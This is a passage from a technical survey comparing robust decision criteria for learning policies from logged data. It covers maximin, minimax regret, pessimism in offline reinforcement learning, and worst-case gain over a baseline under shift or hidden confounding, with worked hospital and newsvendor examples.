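They also tested the learner on data from a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients. They trained it on patients from some countries and evaluated it on 2,002 patients from four others. The policy had to keep the average probability of giving heparin below 30%. They estimated that 43.4% of patients would be alive and independent after six months, compared with 36.3% under the same learner with both radii set to zero. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points. This is some evidence that preparing for a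 shift can improve average results in new countries, but it comes from only four countries, and the test did not measure worst-case value.

The cap on heparin was important to the design because, without such a constraint, the learner can choose the action with the highest pessimistic reward in each context, and that policy is optimal for every mix of contexts. The context set would then lower the guaranteed worst-case value without changing the policy.

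### Worlds in which every policy fails

When a treatment is too scarce for every context, the maximin rule can lead to strange choices. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug for only one of two groups. In the first group, the drug raises the recovery rate from 0.50 to 0.90. In the second, where patients are close to death, it raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.11. If the ambiguity set includes a population made up entirely of the second group, that population is the worst case whichever group gets the drug. The hospital therefore maximizes its worst-case recovery rate by reserving the drug for the second group, which raises that rate from 0.10 to 0.11. If the two groups are in fact equally large, about 31% of patients recover, compared with 50% if the first group had received the drug.

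The hospital has based its choice on a population in which it can achieve almost nothing. A defender of the worst-case criterion can answer that the set of populations was too wide. In this example, the drug goes to the second group only if the set includes populations in which fewer than about one patient in 40 belongs to the first. A hospital with evidence that its population will never look like that should leave such populations out.

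This answer works when there is evidence against the hopeless worlds, but sometimes those worlds are quite plausible. If the hospital still leaves them out because no policy does well in them, it is judging each world by what the best policy could achieve there, which is the comparison the floor was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Pessimism about a small sample

Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning applies the same maximin rule, but its ambiguity set represents statistical error rather than changes in the world. For a single decision, the analyst computes a confidence interval for each action's average reward and chooses the action with the highest lower bound. That bound is the action's lowest value in any world consistent with the log.

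In the earlier example of a good action with many records and a bad one with a single record, comparing averages picks the wrong action about 16% of the time. Suppose the good action has 100 records, and the learner subtracts a penalty of $2/\sqrt{n_a}$ from each action's average before comparing them, where $n_a$ is the number of records for the action. The penalty is 0.2 for the good action and 2 for the bad one, and the error rate falls to about 0.3%.

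Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action in every state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ for uncertainty, and chooses the action with the highest result. If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

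$$V^{\pi^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}\le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $\pi^\star$ is now the best policy in the true world and $H$ is the number of steps.

For a single decision, the chosen action's true value is at least its penalized estimate, which is at least the best action's penalized estimate. The best action's penalized estimate is at most twice its penalty below its true value. The chosen action's true value therefore falls short of the best action's by at most twice the best action's penalty. The chosen action's own penalty does not appear in this bound, so the bound depends only on how well the log covers the best action.

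Under single-policy coverage, the log must contain good records only of the states and actions that the best policy would reach. The people who collected the log may have acted differently most of the time, so the learned policy can do much better than they did.

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL*, make the link to ambiguity sets explicit. They draw a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ around the estimated transition probabilities for each state and action, and put the worst case inside the Bellman equation:

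$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\Big[\max_b Q(s',b)\Big].$$

In one version, the radius limits the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ counts the records for that state and action. With 16 states, four actions and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.4 after 100 records and 0.1 after 1,600. The true transition model then lies in the set with high probability. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, the algorithm needs a number of records of the order of

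$$\frac{C_{\pi^\star}|\mathcal{S}|^2}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $C_{\pi^\star}$ is the largest ratio of the best policy's visits to the log's visits and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

One experiment compared the robust algorithm with ordinary value iteration on FrozenLake, a small game in which the player must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. When the log covered the best policy but few other actions, the robust algorithm found the best policy with about 4,000 records, while value iteration had not found it after 100,000. When the log covered every action equally, both found it, but the robust algorithm needed more records.

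A set of this kind shrinks toward nothing as data accumulate, so it offers no lasting protection against a change in the environment. Luong and colleagues' learner uses fixed radii to guard against such a change and a penalty that shrinks with more data to guard against sampling error.

### Whether pessimism is the best rule for a small sample

A learning rule is *minimax optimal* if its largest regret over all possible problems is as small as any rule can make it, up to a constant factor. Regret here means how far the rule's choice falls short of the best action in the true world, averaged over the logs that world might have produced. Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as minimax optimal for a class of problems with linear structure, up to factors that depend on the dimension and the number of steps. Xiao and colleagues show that, with one decision and a fixed number of records for each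 action, minimax optimality does little to distinguish pessimism from other rules.

They consider every rule that picks the action with the highest score

$$\hat\mu_a+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the action's average reward in the log. A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, zero gives the greedy rule that compares averages, and a positive $\alpha$ gives optimism, which favours rarely tried actions. For any $\alpha$ within a certain range around zero, the largest regret is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{\min_a n_a}$, ignoring logarithms. No rule can do better than that order. The least-tried action determines the worst case for all of them: an optimist suffers when that action is bad, and a pessimist when it is good.

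No rule comes close to the best possible result on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule there are problems on which its regret is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another minimax-optimal rule. In their simulations with 100 actions, pessimism performed best when the log contained many records of a good action, while optimism performed best when the log covered the bad actions well and barely covered the good ones.

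Two findings favour pessimism. First, pessimism and optimism each did better on half of the problems with two actions, but as the number of actions grew, pessimism did better on nearly all of them. Optimism does better only when the people who collected the data tried the bad actions often and the good ones rarely, which seems unlikely if they were competent doctors. The second finding uses a different criterion, which divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. Pessimism is optimal by this criterion up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the ratio can grow without limit for the greedy and optimistic rules.

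The lower bound of Jin and colleagues has this form because it divides the shortfall by the uncertainty along the best policy's path. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other. Pessimism stands out from other rules if the goal is to do well where the log is informative about the best policy, but it is one of many acceptable rules if only the largest regret counts.

In *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) accept this finding and defend pessimism on the first of those grounds. They study a learner that acts in every round but sees only the reward of an action chosen by a separate behaviour policy. Ordinary importance weighting divides each observed reward by $\pi_0(a)$, whereas their method divides by $\pi_0(a)+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is now a small positive number. With $\gamma=0.01$, an action that the behaviour policy takes half the time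 keeps 98% of its estimated reward on average, while an action it takes once in 1,000 rounds keeps only 9%.

The result is a *comparator-dependent* guarantee, which bounds the shortfall from any fixed policy $\pi$ according to how well the data cover that policy. Over $n$ rounds with $K$ actions, and with the learning rate set for the level of coverage, the total shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,C(\pi)\,n\log K},\qquad C(\pi)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

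For a policy that always takes the action seen half the time, $C(\pi)=2$. The standard bound without pessimism depends instead on the rarest action, whatever the comparator policy. If that action appears once in 1,000 rounds, the standard bound is about 30 times larger. A larger bound doesn't prove worse performance, but in the experiments of Gabbianelli and colleagues, the method without pessimism could fail to benefit from good coverage. They say their results do not settle whether pessimism is the best way to learn from another policy's data.

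## The case for guarding regret against the best policy

A policy's lowest value depends on how good the policy is and on how harsh the worst world is for every policy. Suppose the hostile world in the four-policy example came with an emergency grant worth 10 under every policy. The values there would be 13 for A, 12 for B, 12.5 for C and 11 for D. The normal world would now be the worst one for all four, and the maximin choice would move from A to B, even though the grant helps all four equally. The regrets would stay the same because the grant raises the best policy's value by the same amount.

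Supporters of regret conclude that nobody should judge a policy by losses that no policy could have avoided. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, argues that maximum regret measures what a planner can lose by not knowing which world is true. A policy with small maximum regret performs close to the best attainable value in every world. Manski also discusses Savage's complaint that the maximin rule is "ultrapessimistic" because it can make people ignore any amount of relevant data. Maximin and minimax regret agree when the best attainable value is the same in every world. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules.

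Anderson and Zachary (2022) give a practical example of the argument in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. If Britain comes to heat its homes with hydrogen, it will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure whatever power stations it builds, so that cost cancels out of the regret. A planner who minimizes the largest regret can therefore ignore it, but one who minimizes the highest total cost has to estimate it, and the estimate can change which power stations look best.

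They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the rule that minimizes the worst cost and 0.329 under the rule that minimizes the worst regret. Minimizing the average cost directly, which requires knowing the probabilities, would give 0.325. The regret rule came close to that figure, but its average cost was only about 4% lower than the other cautious rule's.

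### When a third policy changes the ranking of two others

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the standard objection in 1954. Because regret depends on the best available policy, adding a policy that nobody will choose can change which of the others has the lowest worst-case regret. Suppose the analyst in the four-policy example discovers a fifth policy, E, which is worth 0 in the normal world and 9 in the hostile one.

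| Policy | Normal | Hostile | Worst-case regret without E | Worst-case regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 0 | 9 | – | 9 |

Adding E switches the minimax regret rule's choice from B to A, even though the values of A and B don't change and E has the largest regret. The maximin rule picks A with or without E.

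Decision theorists call the violated principle *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats such violations as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret as a rule for rational choice under ignorance. Anderson and Zachary show that the violations can also do practical harm. If an option is the single best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitably designed extra option. A firm bidding for a contract could therefore submit a second bid that it expects to lose, to make its first one look better. The rule can also produce a cycle when it compares options in pairs, ranking y above x, z above y and x above z.

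Anderson and Zachary consider every rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets. With three or more options, any such rule that avoids menu dependence is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. Someone who can't supply probabilities therefore has to accept menu dependence or use a criterion other than regret.

Manski accepts it, arguing that a violation of the principle matters only if it lowers welfare. He adds that minimax regret never forces a planner to choose a *dominated* option, one that some other option does at least as well as in every world and better than in at least one. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who held that judging a rule by such axioms requires considering the context of the decision.

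E also seems relevant. Before the analyst found it, 3 seemed to be the most anyone could get in the hostile world, so there was little to lose there. E shows that 9 was possible. An option that doesn't raise the best achievable result in any world can't change how the existing options rank. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) bases its account of minimax regret on a weaker principle that reflects this. Under that principle, if the old options already include a best one for every world, adding new options either leaves the choice among the old ones unchanged or leads the rule to pick only new ones.

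I think that reply is enough for most uses in policy learning, where the analyst sets the class of candidate policies and there are no bidders to manipulate it. The analyst still has to choose the class carefully, because a policy that does very well in one world and badly in the others raises the standard for every other policy.

### Regret as an objective for machine learning

Agarwal and Zhang turned Savage's rule into a training objective. They write it in terms of a loss, which can be a prediction error or a reward with its sign reversed. If $L_P(f)$ is the expected loss of function $f$ in world $P$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of functions the learner can choose from, minimax regret optimization (MRO) selects

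$$f_{\text{MRO}}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{Q}}\Big[L_P(f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal{F}}L_P(f')\Big].$$

DRO leaves out the second term. Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the effect this omission can have with a problem in which the learner must estimate a mean under squared-error loss and can answer only 0.3 or 0.6. In the quiet world, every observation is 0.1. In the noisy world, observations are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5.

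| Estimate | Loss, quiet | Loss, noisy | Worst loss | Regret, quiet | Regret, noisy | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

In the noisy world, the variance of the observations adds 0.25 to the loss of every estimate, so the worst-case loss always comes from that world. DRO therefore chooses 0.6, which lowers the loss in the noisy world by 0.03 but raises it in the quiet world by 0.21. MRO subtracts the lowest possible loss in each world before comparing them, and chooses 0.3.

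The result still holds if the learner can give any number instead of choosing between two answers. DRO would then produce 0.5, the mean of the noisy world, and have a regret of 0.16 in the quiet one. MRO would produce 0.3, halfway between the two means, and have a regret of 0.04 in each world.

### Estimating regret by reweighting the log

The learner has records from only one world, $P_0$. To estimate losses in the others, Agarwal and Zhang describe each world by a weight function $w$, which gives the probability of a record in that world divided by its probability under $P_0$. In the hospital example, a population with 80% severe cases instead of 50% gives each severe case a weight of 1.6 and each mild case a weight of 0.4. The estimated loss in that world is

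$$\hat L_w(f)=\frac{w_1\,\ell_1(f)+\cdots+w_n\,\ell_n(f)}{n},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$ and $\ell_i(f)$ is the loss of $f$ on that record. The learner computes the lowest value of $\hat L_w$ for each world, subtracts it, and picks the function whose largest estimated regret is smallest. Like a Kullback-Leibler set, this version of MRO can't prepare for events absent from the log.

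If no weight exceeds $B$ and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability

$$\max_w \mathrm{Regret}_w(\hat f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\max_w \mathrm{Regret}_w(f)+O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

This formula leaves out factors for the complexity of the function class and the number of worlds. The first term on the right is the smallest worst-case regret that any function in the class can achieve, and the second is the error from a finite sample. The full theorem replaces $B/\sqrt n$ with a term proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$ and a smaller term proportional to $B/n$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the average squared weight in any world. Since that average is at most $B$, doubling $B$ requires about twice as many records to keep the same error, rather than the four times as many implied by the simpler formula.

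The same bound applies to policies if the loss is the negative of the importance-weighted reward. The two kinds of weight then multiply, so poor coverage and a large shift amplify each other's effects. When we evaluate "always A" in the population with 80% severe cases, each severe patient who received drug A counts $5\times1.6=8$ times.

For squared loss, Agarwal and Zhang prove a faster rate when the function class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. If $\rho^\star$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret, the bound becomes

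$$\rho^\star+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\rho^\star B}{n}}+\frac{B}{n}\right).$$

When one function is best in every world, $\rho^\star$ is zero and quadrupling the records cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half. The bound shrinks faster because two functions with similar predictions make similar errors on each record, so most of the noise cancels when the learner subtracts one loss from the other. DRO compares raw losses, whose noise doesn't cancel. Agarwal and Zhang give a case with two worlds and $B=2$ in which DRO's error in worst-case loss shrinks no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. The faster rate applies to models that predict rewards, not to policies, because a policy's value isn't a squared loss.

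A single hard-to-estimate world can still loosen the bound for all the others. To address this, Agarwal and Zhang divide each world's regret by a factor that grows with that world's weights before taking the maximum. If one function is best in every world, each world's bound then depends only on its own weights.

### Solving it as a repeated game

With a finite list of worlds, Agarwal and Zhang find the MRO solution by simulating a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary spreads a total weight of one over the worlds, equally at first. In each round the learner finds the best response, the function with the lowest average loss under the current weights. The adversary then updates the weight $\rho_t(w)$ of each world:

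$$\rho_{t+1}(w)\;\propto\;\rho_t(w)\,\exp\!\big\{\eta\,\big[\hat L_w(f_t)-\hat L_w(\hat f_w)\big]\big\}.$$

Here $f_t$ is the learner's latest function, $\hat f_w$ is the best function for world $w$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Worlds where the learner has more regret gain weight. This strategy is *no-regret* in a different sense, which is that over many rounds the adversary does nearly as well as if it had known the best fixed weights from the start.

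In the example with the two estimates, the learner begins with 0.3, which has regret only in the noisy world. The adversary moves weight to that world until it has more than seven eighths of the total, and then 0.6 becomes the better answer. But 0.6 has a large regret in the quiet world, so the adversary moves weight back. Over many rounds, the learner uses 0.6 about one time in eight. Choosing randomly in that proportion gives an expected regret of about 0.026 in both worlds, slightly less than the 0.03 that always answering 0.3 gives in the noisy world.

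After $T$ rounds, the mix of all the learner's functions has a worst-case regret on the data within $2B\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{W}|/T}$ of the smallest possible, where $|\mathcal{W}|$ is the number of worlds. Agarwal and Zhang suggest $n^2$ rounds for $n$ records, which means training a model 100 million times for 10,000 records.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, avoid this problem when the expected losses are convex. They keep one auxiliary model per world to track the lowest achievable loss there, and in each round they update every model slightly with one fresh sample from each world. With $m$ worlds, the error after $t$ rounds is of the order of $\sqrt{(\log m)/t}$, up to logarithmic factors in $t$, which is nearly the best possible. So for a short list of worlds that the learner can sample from, minimizing regret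 is not much harder than minimizing the worst loss.

### An example in which DRO chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example, with two worlds and three functions, that counts against their own method. The losses below are calculated with its small constant set to 0.01.

| Function | Loss, world 1 | Loss, world 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
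| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

MRO chooses $f_2$ and DRO chooses $f_3$. Most people would prefer DRO's choice, since $f_3$ is only 0.01 worse than $f_2$ in world 1 and 0.5 better in world 2.

The problem is caused by $f_1$, even though neither rule chooses it. It has no loss in world 1, so $f_2$ and $f_3$ have regrets of 0.5 and 0.51 there. Those regrets are so large that the large advantage of $f_3$ in world 2 doesn't affect the maximum. Without $f_1$, the worst-case regrets would be 0.5 for $f_2$ and 0.01 for $f_3$, and MRO would agree with DRO. This is menu dependence again, and here it leads to a worse decision. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best functions for different worlds vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

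The paper's own algorithm would avoid this mistake, because it can return a mix of functions. Using $f_1$ 46% of the time and $f_3$ otherwise gives expected losses of about 0.28 and 0.68, which beats $f_2$ in both worlds. The example is therefore strongest against learners that must choose a single function. The two rules still select different mixes when mixing is allowed, since the best mix for DRO uses $f_1$ only 10% of the time and has a loss of about 0.46 in each world.

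### A comparator that changes with the world

A Wasserstein set contains infinitely many worlds, so the learner can't work out the best decision for each one in advance. Fiechtner and Blanchet write the worst-case regret of a decision $\theta$ as

$$\max_{\beta}\;h(\beta),\qquad h(\beta)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta,\xi)-\ell(\beta,\xi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\xi$ is the uncertain outcome and $\beta$ is the decision of a rival who knows the distribution. DRO needs only a search over distributions, which duality can often reduce to a small problem. Regret also needs a search over rivals, and $h$ can have several peaks, so an algorithm that keeps climbing may stop at the wrong one.

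The search is manageable for a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that any local maximum of $h$ among rival orders smaller than the vendor's is the highest point in that range, and that the same holds among larger orders, so two searches are enough. With a radius of 10, DRO lowers the usual order from 116.6 papers to 111.5, while DRRO raises it to 125.5 because an unsold paper costs only 0.1 and a missed sale costs 1.9. DRRO's larger order reduces worst-case regret from 8.79 under DRO to 3.07 and lowers worst-case profit only from 167.57 to 166.55.

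Kurtz and van Parys find it paradoxical that a robust method can be more optimistic than one that ignores uncertainty. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the direction of the adjustment should depend on what the vendor stands to gain or lose. If papers cost 1.5, the DRRO order shrinks as the radius grows, but at a cost of 1 it stays at the usual quantity.

### When minimizing regret changes nothing

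In many smooth problems, the decision that is best for the observed data also has the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose a workshop makes $\theta$ units at a total cost of $\theta^2$ and sells each for $2\xi$, where $\xi$ has a mean of 10 in the data. If the true mean is $\mu$, the best output is $\mu$, and any other output earns $(\theta-\mu)^2$ less in expected profit. A Wasserstein set of order 2 and radius 2 allows means from 8 to 12. The midpoint, 10, minimizes the largest shortfall, and would do so for any other radius. DRO optimizes for the lowest mean, 8, which gives an output of 8 units. This raises the lowest expected profit from 60 to 64 but raises worst-case regret from 4 to 16.

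Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the ordinary solution is exactly regret-optimal at every radius when the loss is jointly quadratic in the decision and the outcome and strictly convex in the decision, the decision is unconstrained, and the Wasserstein distance has order 2 or more. For other smooth losses with a unique ordinary solution, the result holds approximately at small radii. As the radius shrinks, the regret-optimal decision moves by an amount that becomes negligible relative to the radius, whereas the DRO decision typically moves in proportion to it. Analysts who accept regret as their criterion can therefore often keep their existing method, but in these cases the criterion won't provide a policy that behaves more cautiously after a shift.

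Linear regression falls outside the exact result because its coefficients multiply the uncertain inputs before the error is squared. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) study regression problems after a shift of size $\varepsilon$, where the condition number, a measure of how much regret a small shift can cause, is at most $\kappa$. No method can guarantee regret below the order of $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ on all these problems, and MRO achieves that order. Ordinary least squares can have unlimited regret.

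DRO's rate can be worse than the best rate by a factor of about $\sqrt{\min(p,m)}+\sqrt{m/\kappa}$. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, this factor is at least 10, ignoring constants, but with a single output DRO is as good as MRO. Nietert and Kuhn also rewrite MRO exactly as a convex problem. However, ordinary least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficient matrix achieves the same rate as MRO. Their results therefore support using regret to measure performance more than they support MRO as the only way to reduce it.

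### Hard cases and approximations

Worst-case regret is harder to handle when the loss has kinks, as the newsvendor's does. It follows one straight line when papers are left over and another when they run out. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that for general losses of this type, which are the maximum of several linear functions, even computing the worst-case regret of one given decision is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem. This is true even with the simplest Wasserstein distance, although DRO remains tractable for the same losses. The difficulty comes from the large space of possible rivals. With a short list of candidate policies, an analyst can compare them in pairs, provided the worst-case difference within each pair is computable.

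For the hard cases, Fiechtner and Blanchet propose an approximation that requires solving only one convex problem. In the exact problem, the rival must use a single decision $\beta$. The approximation splits the probability of each record into parts and lets the rival use a different decision for each part, as long as the decisions average to $\beta$. This gives the rival some of the foresight that ex-post regret allows, so the approximate regret lies between ex-ante and ex-post regret.

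The estimate exceeds the true regret by at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ is the radius and $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the outcome. That guarantee is weak, because the regret of the ordinary solution is also at most $2L\delta$. The experiments are more encouraging. In a problem with two products and 100 records, the approximate policy had almost the same regret as the exact one. In a one-product test with 300 records, the method took about 0.1 seconds, while an earlier approximation by Cho and Yang could take more than 90 seconds.

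Ex-post regret has a simpler form when costs are linear. Bitar shows that the worst-case expected regret of a decision $x$ over a Wasserstein set of radius $r$ is its expected regret under the reference distribution plus

$$r\,\max_{v\in\mathcal{X}}\|x-v\|_*,$$

which is $r$ times the distance from $x$ to the farthest allowed decision. Finding that farthest decision is also NP-hard in general, but it is easy when one can list the corners of the allowed set $\mathcal{X}$. The penalty pulls decisions towards the middle of the set. For example, suppose a government divides a budget between two programmes with uncertain unit costs, and the Wasserstein distance adds up the absolute changes in the two costs. The rule then splits the budget equally unless the expected costs differ by more than $r$.

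## The case for guarding the gain over a baseline

A hospital considering a new treatment policy already has one in use, and minimizing worst-case regret does not guarantee that the new policy will do at least as well. In the four-policy example, it selects B, which is worth 0.5 less in the hostile world than C, the current policy. Supporters of worst-case gain hold that a new policy must first do no worse than current practice in every world the hospital considers possible.

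*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) motivates this view with the history of hormone replacement therapy. Early studies of health records suggested that the therapy protected women against heart disease, and doctors began to prescribe it for this. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomized trial in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% fewer cases of coronary heart disease. In the trial, the therapy raised the number of cases, and the researchers stopped that arm early. One explanation is that women who sought out the therapy also had healthier habits, which the records did not show.

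### Limiting what an unrecorded factor can do

Kallus and Zhou count outcomes as losses, so lower numbers are better. They define regret as a policy's loss minus the baseline's loss, so negative regret is an improvement. Unlike Savage's regret, theirs compares the policy with the same baseline in every world. Reversing the sign turns their worst-case regret into worst-case gain, and all results below are reported as gains.

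Their method is for single decisions. It relies on a *sensitivity parameter* $\Gamma\ge 1$, which limits how far an unrecorded factor could have shifted the odds of the logged action. Let $e$ be the probability of that action given the recorded context, and $e^*$ its probability given the unrecorded factor as well. The assumption is

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

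With $\Gamma=1$ there is no hidden confounding. A larger $\Gamma$ turns each importance weight $w=1/e$ into an interval from $1+(w-1)/\Gamma$ to $1+\Gamma(w-1)$. In the hospital example, a mild patient on drug B has a weight of 5, so with $\Gamma=1.5$ the true weight could be anywhere from 3.67 to 7.

For each candidate policy, the algorithm looks for the weights within these intervals that minimize the gain over the baseline. It sorts the records for each action by their contribution to the gain. The worst weights are always the highest allowed for records below a cut-off and the lowest allowed for records above it, so the algorithm only has to find the cut-off. It then adjusts the policy to do better under those weights and repeats.

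Suppose the hospital's baseline is "always A" and the candidate is "always B". With $\Gamma=1.5$, the worst-case weights count failures on B and recoveries on A more heavily. The estimated recovery rate for B falls from 0.70 to 0.62, and the rate for A rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The worst-case gain is −0.03, so the candidate fails.

The baseline's gain over itself is zero, so the best worst-case gain is at least zero whenever the baseline is among the candidate policies. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's true gain is at least its estimated worst-case gain minus an error that shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. This guarantee requires the true weights to lie within the intervals, and more records don't narrow the intervals.

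The analyst can't estimate $\Gamma$ from the log, but can measure how much each recorded variable affects the estimated odds of treatment. Kallus and Zhou do this by leaving out one variable at a time. In the hormone therapy data, apart from strong predictors such as age, leaving out a variable changed the odds by a factor of between about 0.8 and 1.2. An analyst who doubts that any missing variable is as informative as age could therefore guard against values of $\Gamma$ up to about 1.2.

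The method was tested by learning policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluating them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, minus an artificial bonus for treated women that represented other benefits of the therapy. When the bonus was moderate, standard methods did worse than treating no one, while the robust method did better than treating no one for some values of $\Gamma$. When the bonus was large, a standard method that treated many women did better than the robust one, which stayed too close to the baseline of treating no one.

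### Sharper bounds

The weights that defeated "always B" are impossible. They imply that 44% of patients are mild cases when the algorithm evaluates B and 53% when it evaluates A, although exactly half of the patients in the log are mild cases. The method allows them because it requires the weights to be consistent only across all patients who received a given drug, not within each level of severity.

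*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing requirement that the bounds be *sharp*, meaning that no tighter bounds follow from the same data and assumptions. Among mild patients, the 20% who received B recovered at a rate of 0.90. With $\Gamma=1.5$, the other 80% would have had a failure rate on B of at most 15%, compared with 10% for those who received it. The lowest possible recovery rate on B is therefore $0.2\cdot0.90+0.8\cdot0.85=0.86$. The same reasoning gives A a highest possible rate of about 0.81, so B is better for mild patients by at least 0.047. The minimum advantage happens to be the same for severe patients.

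"Always B" now passes the test at $\Gamma=1.5$. The hospital can switch everyone to B if $\Gamma$ is at most 5/3, but only the mild patients if $\Gamma$ is between 5/3 and 2. Above 2, it has to keep everyone on A.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive sharp bounds on a policy's value for any number of treatments. Both groups also correct their estimates so that small errors in the underlying models have almost no effect on the result. Jin and colleagues therefore only need those errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which allows flexible machine-learning models. Kallus and Zhou's method needs the estimated action probabilities to converge at the faster rate $n^{-1/2}$ to keep its own rate.

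Hess and colleagues simulated data with one recorded and one unrecorded factor, and gave the robust methods the correct $\Gamma$. The table shows the average gain over choosing treatments at random.

| Method | $\Gamma=2$ | $\Gamma=6$ | $\Gamma=10$ | $\Gamma=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, assuming no hidden factor | 1.30 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Kallus and Zhou | 1.21 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
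| Hess and colleagues | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

They also used data from a randomized stroke trial with four treatment options. To create hidden confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, and then removed the blood pressure variable. Their method found the best policy, while Kallus and Zhou's soon returned to the baseline as $\Gamma$ increased.

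These results are weaker evidence for guarding the gain than they seem, because the winning method maximizes worst-case value. Hess and colleagues offer a version for gains, but it subtracts the baseline's best possible value from the policy's worst possible value, even if the two can't occur in the same world. In the hospital with $\Gamma=1.5$, "always A" could cure 12 fewer patients in 100 than itself under that bound. The bound also subtracts the same amount from every policy's score, so the baseline can't affect which policy is chosen.

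### A changing population

Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, assumes that there is no hidden confounding and protects against a change in the mix of contexts. The paper introduces a policy's value as its gain over treating no one, but the algorithm maximizes

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(2\pi(X)-1)\,\tau(X)\big],$$

where $\pi(x)$ is 1 if the policy treats people with context $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\tau(x)$ is the average effect of treating them. This is twice the gain over tossing a coin for each person.

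The two objectives can lead to different choices. Suppose a government must treat everyone or no one, and the average effect is between −0.05 and 0.20, depending on the population. Treating everyone has a worst-case gain of −0.05 over treating no one, so a government maximizing this worst-case gain would treat no one. Under Mandal's objective, treating everyone scores −0.05 and treating no one scores −0.20, so the government would treat everyone. Mandal notes that the analysis extends to the gain over treating no one.

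The main theorem gives an error that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ when few people have treatment effects close to zero and the candidate policies include the one that treats exactly the people who benefit. That policy is best for every mix of contexts, so worst-case value, regret and gain would all select it, and the choice of criterion makes no difference where the fast rate applies.

### Improving on the behaviour policy over many steps

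*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to sequences of decisions, with the behaviour policy as the baseline. The algorithm is a game between a learner, which proposes a policy $\pi$, and a critic, which responds with a function $f(s,a)$ that estimates the value of each action in each state. The critic is trained to make $\pi$ look worse than the behaviour policy while staying close to the data.

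The score of the policy is

$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],$$

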